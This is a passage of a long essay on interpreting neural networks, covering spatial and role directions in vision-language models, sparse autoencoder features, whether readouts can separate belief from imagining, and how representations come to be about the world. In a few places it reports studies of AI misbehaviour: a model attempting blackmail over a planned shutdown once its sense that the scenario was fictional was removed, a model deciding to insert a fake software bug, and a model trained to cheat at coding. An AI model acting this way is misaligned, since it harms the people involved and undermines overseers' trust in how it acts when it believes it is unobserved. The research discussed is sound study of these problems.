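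The researchers then examined the internal states of three vision-language models, giving them either a picture or a written description of the same scene. They also gave the description to the language model underlying each one. When the objects had changed places, the original answer could be restored by patching the picture or description in early layers, the object words in the question in middle layers, or the final token in late layers. When only the roles had changed, patching the scene had no effect. This is expected because the scene was the same in both runs and the model processes it before the question.

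To separate an object's position from everything else about it, Song and colleagues took the state at each mention of, say, a red circle, and subtracted the average state for all red circles. They then averaged what remained over all objects in the same position:

location vector for "left" = average, over objects on the left, of (**h** − average **h** for that kind of object)

These vectors identified positions in scenes that the researchers hadn't used to compute them. In scenes with three objects, the vectors for "left", "middle" and "right" fell in that order along a line.

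In the steering test, the researchers left the picture and the question alone but exchanged the two objects' location vectors at the words naming them:

**h** ← **h** + α(new location vector − old location vector)

The models often answered as if the objects had changed places. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped at the most effective layer.

| Input | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
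|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 75.0 | 93.8 | 87.5 |
| Description | 53.6 | 87.0 | 82.3 |
| Description, underlying language model only | 47.4 | 65.1 | 46.4 |

So the range of 75 to 94 per cent applies only to pictures. Random directions of the same length had much weaker effects, as did location vectors with shuffled labels and directions at right angles to the correct one. If the vector for "left" simply made the model more likely to say "left", that effect should mostly have cancelled out in the averages, which include objects both as targets and as landmarks. The correct answer is "left" when the object on the left is the target and "right" when it is the landmark.

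The researchers computed the role direction by comparing an object's state when it was the target with its state when it was the landmark. Since a target usually comes first in a question, they averaged over two wordings with opposite orders so that the direction wouldn't just reflect which object came first. Pushing the target's state away from this direction and the landmark's state towards it made the correct answer less likely, and had a larger effect than pushing along random directions at right angles to it. Pushing the opposite way made the correct answer more likely. Using directions computed from artificial scenes, the researchers also made the models more consistent about reversed roles in photographs. Consistency improved in all nine combinations of model and input on two sets of photographs, and in seven of the nine on a third. The largest gain was on the third set, from 48.3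 to 66.1 per cent.

In his slides, Paperno connects the two directions with Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and how it presents it. The location vector changes when the scene changes but not when the roles change, so it behaves like a property of the thing referred to. The role direction behaves like part of how the question presents that thing. This describes the results fairly, but representing a property of a thing isn't the same as referring to that thing. If someone replaced the blue square with another exactly like it, the location vector would stay the same, just as the woman's image fits both her cup and its replica.

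The study also covers only four spatial relations among two or three simple objects on a fixed grid, and its questions follow templates. The patching results come only from pairs that the models answered correctly. The three models are fairly small, with 7 to 12 billion adjustable numbers, and larger ones might work differently.

### Shown or described

Song and colleagues found similar mechanisms for pictures and descriptions, but this doesn't settle whether the same direction represents "left" in both. A better-known result suggests that a single feature can represent the same thing in both. In 2024, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in a language model. According to Paperno, both pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it in several languages activated the feature. When the researchers amplified it, the model began to describe itself as the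 bridge, so the feature also affected the model's output.

This is about as close as current networks come to the case of seeing and picturing the cup. But a picture and a description both reach the network from outside, whereas the woman produces her mental image herself. A description also usually leaves out things that a picture shows, such as the exact angle of the bridge, so a shared feature is evidence only that the two states share part of their content.

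In *Circuits Updates*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) of the AI company Anthropic studied how a model processes faces drawn with typed characters or written as drawing code. One feature responded to the eyes in both, and to mentions of eyes in prose in various languages, according to a passage that Willison quotes in *Visual Features Across Modalities* (2025). All of these inputs are text, so the result covers different ways of representing eyes in text, not images. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates as preliminary, like results a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

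In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a related method to follow features from layer to layer. When a model captioned a picture of Mars, a feature for planets in general fed into more specific ones, which led to a feature that combined the planet's appearance with the word "Mars". They also found separate visual circuits (sets of network components that work together) for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

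The main finding of *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) is that models use largely separate circuits to do the same task with pictures and with text. The researchers gave three models five tasks in both versions, such as counting the bananas in a picture and counting them in a written list. For each version, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved over 80 per cent of the model's performance. On average, the picture and text circuits shared only 18 per cent of their components. The parts that processed the picture or list had almost nothing in common. The parts that processed the question overlapped by 12 per cent, and those that produced the answer by 38 per cent.

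The researchers then swapped parts between the two circuits. Performance changed little when they swapped the parts that processed the question or produced the answer, even though these parts had mostly different components in each circuit. It fell a lot when they swapped the parts that processed the picture or list. So the network processes the two kinds of input differently at first, but the later steps perform much the same function.

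These results are compatible with shared features. A feature is a direction in a network's internal state, and a circuit is the machinery that produces and uses that state, so different circuits can produce the same features. Timing may explain the rest of the results. Nikankin and colleagues found that the states for pictures came to resemble those for text only in later layers, and Paperno cites other work that puts the change in the middle to late layers. When Nikankin and colleagues copied the later states for pictures back into earlier layers, this closed about a third of the gap between the models' accuracy on pictures and on text. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the information about the picture was probably present early but reached a usable format too late.

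### How far to trust the dictionary

The method researchers use can affect whether they find one feature or two for the same thing. Lee and colleagues studied CLIP and three similar networks, which place pictures and captions in a common space. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on pictures and on captions, then matched features that tended to be active for a picture and its caption. The two features in one matched pair responded to baseball, and their directions were about 55 degrees apart (a cosine distance of 0.42, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle).

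Lee and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a sparse autoencoder with enough entries does best by using two for such a pair, because it can then reconstruct both directions accurately. This explains why standard autoencoders often find one feature for a pictured zebra and another for the words "a zebra in the savannah", an example from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). That paper chooses entries differently and finds more features that respond to both pictures and words. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) gets more shared features by training on matched pairs. But if training rewards an autoencoder for finding shared features, finding them is weaker evidence that the network already had them.

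Whether two states are the same vehicle depends on whether the mechanisms that use them treat them alike, so the 55-degree angle between the two directions does not establish that the network has two vehicles for baseball. A mechanism that read along the line halfway between them would pick up about 89 per cent of each and might not distinguish them. The matched features may also differ slightly in content. They were active together fairly often (with a correlation of 0.67), but one might respond to players and bats and the other to the name of the game.

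Researchers now tend to use sparse autoencoders more cautiously than the Golden Gate Bridge example might suggest. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), two features can share a label but have different directions or causal roles, so conclusions about the geometry of features in text may not hold for networks that also process images. Some labels also come from other models. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026), one model described the pictures that most activated a feature, and a second compared these descriptions with the most activating texts to judge whether the feature meant the same thing in pictures and text. This method can label thousands of features, but a mistake by either model can produce a wrong label.

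Another problem is *feature splitting*. An autoencoder may find one broad feature or several narrower ones, depending on settings the researchers choose, and the method can't determine which is correct. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think this is troubling only if each network has a single true set of features. Biologists can study an organ, its cells or the molecules in them without asking which of these is the real mechanism. This seems right about the choice between broad and narrow features, but it doesn't justify giving a feature the wrong label.

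### A label is a hypothesis

Williams and colleagues point out that "feature" can mean a direction inside a network or the thing in the world that the direction represents. The first is a vehicle and the second is a content. When researchers say they have found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they have found a vehicle and proposed a content for it, a hypothesis they can test.

There are usually several rival hypotheses about what a feature represents. A feature that activates for the Golden Gate Bridge might represent that bridge, red suspension bridges in general, or famous sights in San Francisco. To help decide between these, researchers could check whether it also activates for pictures of a similar red bridge in Lisbon or descriptions of other sights in San Francisco. They could then amplify the feature and see whether the model talks about the Golden Gate Bridge in particular. A label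 is better supported if what activates the feature and what amplifying it does both point to the same content.

Some standard tests can't distinguish between rival labels. Williams and colleagues cite an argument by the philosopher Harding about a method that repeatedly removes from a state whatever a linear probe could use to detect a property. If that property nearly always occurs with another, as being a cat does with being furry in most pictures, the method may remove both. If the model's behaviour then changed, we couldn't tell which property had mattered.

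### Are prediction and control enough?

An interpretability researcher may reply that how we label a direction matters less than what we can do with it. If adding the role direction makes a model more consistent about photographs, the direction is useful regardless of what it represents. Williams and colleagues partly agree. They say we should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different purposes may call for different divisions.

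Baker and colleagues also allow that the "user" of a state can be someone outside the system. For example, a security system could identify people by their brain waves and ignore whatever those patterns represent for them. Similarly, a probe could warn engineers of a fault even if the network made no use of the information the probe detected.

The reply is right about such uses, but content still matters for prediction, because rival labels lead to different predictions in new cases. Suppose every description in a study lists the objects from left to right. A direction that tracks which object is mentioned first would look the same as one that tracks which object is on the left. Anyone who labelled the first direction "left" would make wrong predictions when a description listed the objects from right to left. Song and colleagues included descriptions in both orders, so their study can distinguish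 the two labels.

The reply is stronger if two labels fit equally well in every case that could arise. Suppose researchers could predict and control everything a network did with its bridge feature, and both "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "a bridge that looks exactly like it" fitted. Engineers would not need to choose between the labels, and Egan might say that the choice depends on what the theorist wants to explain. But anyone who thinks that causal history fixes reference would still ask which label is correct, because the pictures and descriptions in the training data came from one actual bridge, and the network's activations alone would not show which.

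## Can a reading tell what a network accepts from what it merely entertains?

Researchers might be able to tell from a language model's activations that it represents a certain bridge as closed, but they may still not know whether the model is relying on this or has just read a story in which the bridge is closed. People can believe, imagine, suppose or intend the same thing, so a reading that gives only the content doesn't show which attitude the model takes towards it. The most important difference here is between accepting a content, which means relying on it in reasoning and action, and entertaining it, which means representing it without relying on it.

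### One content, four attitudes

Take a model that plans routes for delivery vans. "The bridge is closed" could enter its work in at least four ways.

| How the content arises | Attitude | What it should lead the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| A driver reports that the bridge is closed | Believing the driver | Send vans another way, unless the driver turns out to be unreliable |
| A user asks for a story in which the bridge is closed | Imagining | Make the characters take a ferry, but go on sending vans over the bridge |
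| The model plans to have the bridge closed for a parade | Intending | Ask the city to close it, but use it until then |
| Camera pictures show barriers and no traffic | Concluding | Send vans another way, unless the barriers turn out to be on another road |

A probe for the closed bridge might respond in all four cases. The model accepts the content both when it believes the driver and when it reaches its own conclusion, though the sources differ. It could also have disbelieved the driver, so researchers could know where a content came from without knowing whether the model accepted it. They couldn't determine this from the model's words either, because the same sentence could appear in a story and in a warning to drivers.

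### Attitudes as well as contents

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should try to identify a system's attitudes to whole propositions, not only the concepts active in it. For example, it matters a great deal whether an AI system believes that a war has broken out or has a war as its goal.

Chalmers proposes a long-term challenge that he calls *thought logging*. A second system would take the details of a network's computation and list its most important attitudes over time. Part of the log for the delivery model might read:

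- Goal: the parcel arrives by noon.
- Judgement (credence 0.9): the bridge is closed.
- Goal: the van takes the tunnel.

Credence is degree of belief, from 0 to 1. A log like this would mainly cover attitudes active at the time. A model may also have standing beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which its weights encode even when no activation does.

Some philosophers would object that a network can't believe or want anything because it has no mind. Chalmers replies that we can define broader attitudes that don't require one. Even a thermostat represents the temperature as being 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Attitudes of this kind are enough for the delivery model, since where it sends the vans shows whether it accepts that a bridge is closed or merely entertains the idea.

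No existing method could produce a full thought log. One obstacle is that a list of active concepts doesn't show how they combine. *Bridge*, *tunnel*, *open* and *closed* might all be active whether the bridge or the tunnel was closed. Chalmers describes some progress by Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name went with which country. They could then read off, for example, that Greg lived in Italy. But they had to choose these categories beforehand, and a full log should also include attitudes that nobody expected.

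Goals are harder to find because researchers would need examples in which they already knew the model's goals to train a probe for them, whereas a probe for a proposition requires only examples in which they know whether the proposition is true. Some models write out their reasoning, which may mention goals and probabilities, but Chalmers cites evidence that this text is often wrong about why a model gave its answer. It probably also leaves a lot out.

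### Looking for something like belief

Most research on attitudes in networks concerns something like belief. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Belinda Li and colleagues (2021) gave a network short texts about miniature worlds, such as "The key is in the chest". They trained probes to tell from its activations whether statements about these worlds were true. The probes had some success, which suggests that the network represented the statements but is weaker evidence that it believed them. In a miniature world, a statement is true if the text says or implies it. The probes therefore could not separate what the network accepted from what the text said, and a story about a closed bridge might produce the same result.

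Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they altered the activations so that a black tile read as white, the network made moves that suited the altered board, so it was using this information about the board. But a person who wonders what she would play if that tile were white also chooses a move to suit a white tile, without believing that it is white. The experiment had no condition in which the network merely supposed something about the board.

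Meng and colleagues (2022) edited a language model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when other researchers gave it the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would normally make both inferences, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

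A state representing an imagined bridge closure could meet the usual conditions for having content, such as carrying information and affecting what the system does. To show that a state tracks acceptance, researchers also need cases in which what the model accepts differs from what it has read or written. The table gives invented probe scores, from 0 to 1, for "the bridge is closed" in three kinds of state: one that tracks acceptance, one that tracks the latest text, and one that responds to any mention of closure.

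| Case | Tracks acceptance | Tracks the latest text | Tracks the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable map says that the bridge is closed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A reliable map says that the bridge is *not* closed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The map says it is not closed, then the model reads a story in which it is | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The map says it is closed, then the model plays an official who denies it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

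A probe tested only on cases like the first could be tracking any of the three. Testing it on negation would show whether it tracks only the topic, but researchers need fiction or role-play to distinguish accepting a content from reading it. Even if a probe passed all four tests, researchers would still have to change the state and see whether the vans took a different route.

A model's answers may also change with the wording of a question. Chalmers thinks that consistently giving the same wrong answer suggests a false belief, whereas a model whose answer depends on the prompt may be making different judgements at different times. A single reading could not show which was happening.

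### Injecting a concept

Experiments on introspection are closer to mental imagery, because researchers give a model content that doesn't come from the text in front of it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. He then told a model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, added the vector on some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything.

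A response counted as a success if the model reported a thought before mentioning the word, identified it correctly and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

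Two controls make it hard to dismiss the result as a bias towards answering "yes", or as the model reporting a thought because this let it talk about bread. In the first, Lindsey injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered "no", and it did not answer "yes" more often. In the second, he invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18 per cent of 50 trials.

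But the model may detect only that something is unusual. Random vectors also led it to report a thought on 9 of 100 trials, though they had to be much stronger. The prompt had also described whatever the model might find as a "thought". When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept. He says he hasn't shown directly that the model represents its own state *as* a thought.

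A second experiment tested whether models confuse an injected concept with text. Lindsey injected a word such as "bread" while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models did both well above chance, so the injection hadn't just made them misread the sentence. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but they did much worse when they weren't told to answer immediately. The two questions may also have drawn on different layers, since middle and late layers often represent more abstract things than the exact words.

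*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar task and scores detecting an injection separately from identifying the concept. This is useful because a model could detect a disturbance and then guess the concept.

### Thinking of one thing while writing another

Lindsey also asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations resembled the vector for that word more closely than the vectors for other words. The resemblance was weaker, but usually still there, when he told them *not* to think about the word. In Opus 4.1 the resemblance had disappeared by the final layer, so the concept had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

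This is a little like picturing an aquarium while copying out a letter. But the word was in the prompt, so the models may partly have been echoing it. When prompts only mentioned the word, as in "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", the effects of the positive and negative versions differed much less, or not at all, so the instruction probably mattered too.

Another Anthropic team, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read such states with a *Jacobian lens*. It works out how a small change in an activation would, on average, affect the words a model might produce then or later. For a state **h** at a given layer,

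word scores = **W** × normalised(**Jh**)

**J** is the average effect of changes at that layer on the final layer, and **W** turns the final layer's state into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the state at that layer makes the model most ready to output, whether or not it outputs them.

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top-ranked word in several layers was *orange*, which appeared in neither the instruction nor the sentence. This is better evidence that the model supplied some of the content itself than the aquarium result is. *Imagine*, *thinking* and *imagery* also ranked highly in some layers.

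Gurnee and colleagues take these words to represent the act of imagining, alongside the fruit. The words could label the model's attitude to the orange or just describe the task. The lens produces a list of words but doesn't show which belong together, as the researchers acknowledge. It might produce the same list for imagining an orange and for reading about someone who imagines one.

We learn more from what a model does with a content. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed *spider*, and when they swapped the directions for *spider* and *ant*, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions. So the model uses the unspoken *spider* as a premise. But this doesn't show whether the model believes it or only supposes it, because people use suppositions as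 premises too.

The same content can also be present without affecting the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read Spanish passages, the word *Spanish* ranked highly whether the researchers asked the model to name the language or to continue the passage. Replacing *Spanish* with *French* changed the language the model named, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

### Labels for fiction

In the role-play experiments, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to play one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet. Just before it replied, the words *fictional* and *disclaimer* often ranked highly. They did not when it played its usual part as Claude, or in an earlier version of the model that had not been trained as an assistant. The text never contained the word "disclaimer", so the model was not repeating it. But the labels seem to apply to the role, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model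 marks each thing the character says as untrue.

A second experiment tested whether such labels affect what the model does. Sonnet 4.5 read an invented company's emails, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. *Fake* and *fictional* appeared in the readout. When the researchers removed the directions for these words and about 25 related directions, the share of trials in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The model also attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials, compared with none before, and treated the shutdown as real in its written reasoning.

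This is the best evidence so far of a state that helps to determine whether a network accepts or merely entertains what it reads. Removing the labels left the affair and the shutdown in the emails but changed how the model treated them. But *this is fictional* is itself a content, and a model could entertain it without accepting it, as when it reads a review that calls a true story fictional. The label is part of an attitude because of its effect on how the model uses everything else, which fits the view that causal role determines attitude.

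A state of this kind can also differ from what the model writes. Sonnet 4.5 had expressed preferences on questions such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. The researchers then began its answer with the option it had not preferred. The word *BUT*, in capitals, appeared strongly in the readout, yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88 per cent of cases. The word suggests some kind of conflict, although we can't tell from it what the model objected to.

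Both Anthropic studies mainly concern the company's own models, so replication by other groups would be valuable. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) commented on the study by Gurnee and colleagues in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* On the workspace theory, people are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities to the human case. They wrote after several exchanges with Lindsey, and the Anthropic team changed its report partly in response to their questions, so this is expert comment rather than an independent test.

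### Ratings of vividness

A language model's answers about how vividly it imagines things can depend on the persona it is told to adopt. *Internal World Models as Imagination Networks in Cognitive Agents* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2025) compared questionnaire answers from 2,743 people with answers from six versions of the Gemma and Llama language models. On one questionnaire, respondents imagine various scenes and rate the vividness of each image from 1 to 5, for a total between 32 and 160. The prompts assigned the models a personality and a level of imagery ability. The models' average total was 43.2 when the prompt gave them aphantasia and 141.3 when it gave them extremely vivid imagery.

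These scores show that a model can answer as a person with a given ability might, but not that it has images, because it could have learned from its training data that people with aphantasia choose low numbers. Lindsey requires a report about an inner state to be *grounded*, meaning it would change if the state did. Ranjan and Odegaard changed the prompt, so the ratings may have depended on the description in it rather than on anything like an image.

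They were mainly interested in how the ratings for different scenes were related. The pattern was similar across groups of people but different in models, and the comparison doesn't show why. Human ratings can be unreliable too, but researchers can compare them with other evidence, such as brain activity that varies with how vivid people say their images are. To support a model's ratings in a similar way, they would need to find a state in the model that varied with its ratings, change that state directly without changing the prompt, and check whether the ratings changed accordingly.

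### Did the content come from outside?

In people, the strength of a signal may help determine whether something seems real. One of Lindsey's failed trials is superficially similar. When he injected "dust" very strongly, the model wrote that there was a faint speck of dust, as if it could see one. But very strong injections also made models write nonsense, so this may have been a general breakdown rather than a mistake about where the idea of dust came from.

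Lindsey ran a better test of whether a network keeps track of what it has produced itself. He asked a model for the first word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that, and it usually answered that the word was an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" *before* the forced answer, Opus 4.1 was more likely to answer that it had meant to say "bread", and it sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the vector for an unrelated word, or injecting the one for "bread" only after the answer, did not have this effect.

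The forced word appeared in the model's own answer, so its position alone could not have shown that someone else had chosen it. The model seems to have compared the word with its earlier activations. This is evidence that the model can check where one kind of output came from, but not that a general mark distinguishes what a model has read from what it has imagined or inferred.

To look for a general mark, researchers could collect many contents that a model sometimes reads in a message and sometimes works out for itself, and calculate

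source vector = average over contents of (**h** when told − **h** when inferred)

They would then let the delivery model infer from the camera pictures that the bridge was closed, and add this vector. If the vector marks source, the model should report that someone told it about the closure, while still treating the bridge as closed. The test must use contents that were not used to calculate the vector, and vary the wording and position of the messages. Otherwise the vector might only distinguish a user's message from the model's own text. Random vectors of the same length should have much less effect.

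Even a successful result would not show whether the model accepted the report of the closure, since that report could have come from a driver the model treated as unreliable. A mark of acceptance would have to change the van's route without changing the model's answer about who reported the closure.

### "The model is thinking about deception"

Gurnee and colleagues found words such as *fake* or *fraud* in readouts from quite different situations, though people sometimes say that a model is thinking about deception when such words appear.

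| Situation | Words in the readout | What they might reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 reads search results that a tester has made up | *fake*, *injection*, *fraud* | Recognising someone else's deception |
| Sonnet 4.5 reads the emails about the affair | *fake*, *fictional* | Recognising an artificial scenario |
| Opus 4.6 can't find a software bug and decides to insert one | *panic*, *fake* | Planning to deceive |
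| A model trained to cheat at coding gets an ordinary coding request | *fake*, *secretly*, *trick* | A tendency to cheat, or earlier training on texts about cheating |

*Fake* appears in all four cases, so the word alone doesn't show whether the model has noticed a deception or is planning one. The model trained to cheat is especially hard to interpret because words about deception appeared in its readout after it had trained on documents describing ways to cheat, but before it had practised any. Practice made these words stronger, while a comparison model showed almost none. The readout may therefore be a useful warning that a model needs checking, even though it doesn't reveal what the model intends.

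A feature that is active whenever a model deceives people might not represent deception. Chalmers makes this point about a feature for sycophancy, or excessive flattery. People can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery, and a feature could likewise reflect a model's tendency to flatter without representing that tendency. A model can also represent deception when it isn't deceiving anyone, such as when it helps someone spot a fraud.

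Williams and colleagues ask whether current models have the states that lying and deception require. Lying usually means saying something one believes to be false in order to mislead someone. Suppose the delivery model tells a driver from a rival firm that the bridge is open, while the readout shows *closed* and *deception*. The model could be lying, or it could be writing a scene about a dishonest dispatcher. If it is lying, it believes the bridge is closed, so it should be sending its own vans through the tunnel.

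## Are a network's internal states about the world?

Asking whether the delivery model believes that the bridge is closed assumes that one of its states is about a bridge. This assumption is open to doubt, because a model trained only on text has never encountered a bridge. It has processed the word "bridge" and the words that tend to occur near it, so its activations may represent only patterns in text.

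### From words to things

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar doubt about older AI systems, which manipulated symbols by following rules. He compared them to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every word leads only to more words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that neural networks seem to be in the same position, although they work with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. A network transforms its vectors by arithmetic alone. The *vector grounding problem* is the question of what, apart from people's interpretation, could make a vector refer to a thing in the world and not merely relate to other vectors.

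A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller suggests that the internal states of a network trained only on text could not be about the world. Two castaways on separate islands telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers each castaway in the other's place. Its messages that mention coconuts may make sense to the castaways, but the octopus has never come across a coconut, so it is hard to believe that it means coconuts by anything it sends.

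"Grounding" can mean connecting a word to sensory images, to other words, to a store of facts, or to what another speaker takes it to mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of these connections solves the problem of *referential grounding*, which is the problem of what connects a representation to the thing it represents. They reason that each one connects a representation to another representation, and we can then ask what connects the second one to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that the problem concerns referential grounding but thinks it remains unsolved.

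Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to test whether adding pictures to the training data would solve the problem. They imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a network that learns from millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect the word "cup" with how cups look and feel. But it would still be learning to continue sequences that other people had produced by dealing with the world, just as a language model does. The recordings contain far more information about cups than text does, but that is a difference of degree. So if learning this way rules out content in a language model, it should rule it out here too.

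### Information and selection

In their own answer, Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories that explain content by function, such as Millikan's and Shea's. They hold that a state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training preserved the state because it carried that information.

Text can help a model meet the first condition because the people who write about bridges have crossed them, or have heard from others who have. Similarly, most of us know about enriched uranium only from other people, but our thoughts are still about uranium. The comparison between people and models is good but imperfect, because someone who reads about uranium has already handled metal and stones. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's complete dependence on other people's words is a substantial difference.

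Another difficulty is that people often write about things that are absent, long past or made up, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is less of a problem for the idea that what people generally write about coconuts is linked to what coconuts are like.

The second condition is there because a state that merely correlated with things could never be mistaken about them. Language models first learn to predict the next token in existing text, and success at this depends on which word comes next, not on how the world is. But companies usually train chatbots further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the model's weights then change so that its answers score better with the second network. Truthfulness is typically one of the standards the people apply. This gives Coelho Mollo and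 Millière the following argument:

1. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing and training preserved the state for that reason.
2. A language model's states can carry information about the world, because the text it learned from does.
3. Training that rewards true answers rewards the model for matching the world, since the world determines which answers are true.
4. So this training can preserve a state because it carries information about the world.
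5. So a language model can have states that represent the world.

The argument shows only how a network's states could come to represent the world. To establish that a particular state in the delivery model does, researchers would have to find one that varies with closures and show that training preserved it because it made the model's answers about bridges true.

More tentatively, the paper suggests that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough by itself to make a network's internal states about the world. The network that learned Othello tracked the tiles because this helped it to predict legal moves. But the rules of Othello limit what can come next much more strictly than anything limits what people write about bridges. The 2023 version of the paper adds that a few examples in a prompt can give a model a temporary function, such as matching colour words to the right mixture of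 red, green and blue, and cites evidence that this works like a small amount of training. But the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it is doubtful that it selects any state in the sense the theory needs.

### Using a resemblance

A map represents a city partly by resembling its layout. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether a network's states could represent the world in a similar way. He calls the resemblance a *structural correspondence*, meaning that relations among the internal states mirror relations among things in the world. In some language models, for example, the distances between the activations for "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" roughly match how different the colours are.

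Correspondence alone is not enough, because correspondences are too easy to find. Distances between states of a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that would have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies. Williams therefore requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence. Its processing must respond to the relations among its states, and its success at some task must depend on how well those relations match the relations among things outside it.

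Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first of these requirements. Merullo and colleagues found that a model produced the name of a country's capital by adding a vector to its internal state. To use invented numbers, if the state for Poland is (5, 2) and the vector is (1, 3), the sum is (6, 5) and the model outputs "Warsaw". If the state for China is (2, 1), adding the same vector gives (3, 4), and the model outputs "Beijing". When the researchers added the vector from the Polish question to the states for other countries, the correct capital often became more likely, though in 37 per cent of cases the vector had no effect. The relation between a country's state and a capital's state therefore seems to affect what the model does.

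Success is harder to define for a text-only model, because it takes in text and produces text. Its states might match the world only because they match the statistics of language, which match the world. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. "Warsaw" would then be wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write next.

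Williams determines a model's task from what its training rewarded. Training on prediction alone would reward a false continuation if people usually wrote it, so the task is prediction. Training on human preferences selects against false answers because they are false, so it can give the model the task of answering truly. Even a model that only predicts text might represent countries' actual capitals to help it predict. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the correct capital and then change it to a wrong one. It might also use only word patterns, without representing the capitals at all.

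Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. People may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so the city most often paired with a country in text may not be its capital. Researchers could adjust a layer to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust it to fit the common word pairs instead, and see which change helps the model more at the task it was trained on. Chen and colleagues (2023) ran something close to half of this experiment. They pushed models' activations away from the ones that fitted a city's actual coordinates, and the models got worse at naming the country it was in. But they didn't compare this with the effect of disturbing word patterns, and they scored the answers for truth although the models had learned only to predict text.

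### Starting outside the network

If Williams is right, nobody could tell from a model's activations alone whether "Warsaw" had become a mistake. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue more generally for starting outside the network. They describe Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. The bank lets her watch the numbers pass through the network's ten layers, but she still can't see why 550 is an assessment of her creditworthiness, or what makes it mean anything.

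The system's history is more helpful. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those given by human credit assessors. With different training data, the same initial program could have learned to estimate people's political affiliations. Cappelen and Dever are *externalists*, who think content depends on things outside the system that has it. They start from the view that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of this causal history. They also think existing externalist theories are too closely based on human beings and need adapting before they can apply to AI.

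The political version of SmartCredit would have different weights, so the example doesn't quite show that history matters beyond what is inside the network. To show that, suppose that one city's credit records and another city's flood records happen to consist of exactly the same numbers. Training would then produce two identical networks, but it seems right to say that one estimates credit risk and the other flood risk.

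Even so, researchers eventually have to examine the network's internal states. Lucie also asks what the number 13,483 in the middle of the network means, and the bank insists that it means nothing by itself. When she asks whether her late credit card payments counted against her, the bank can't tell her. She can learn from the training history what the final score is about, but not which internal states carry information about payments, or whether the network uses those states.

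### Function without evolution

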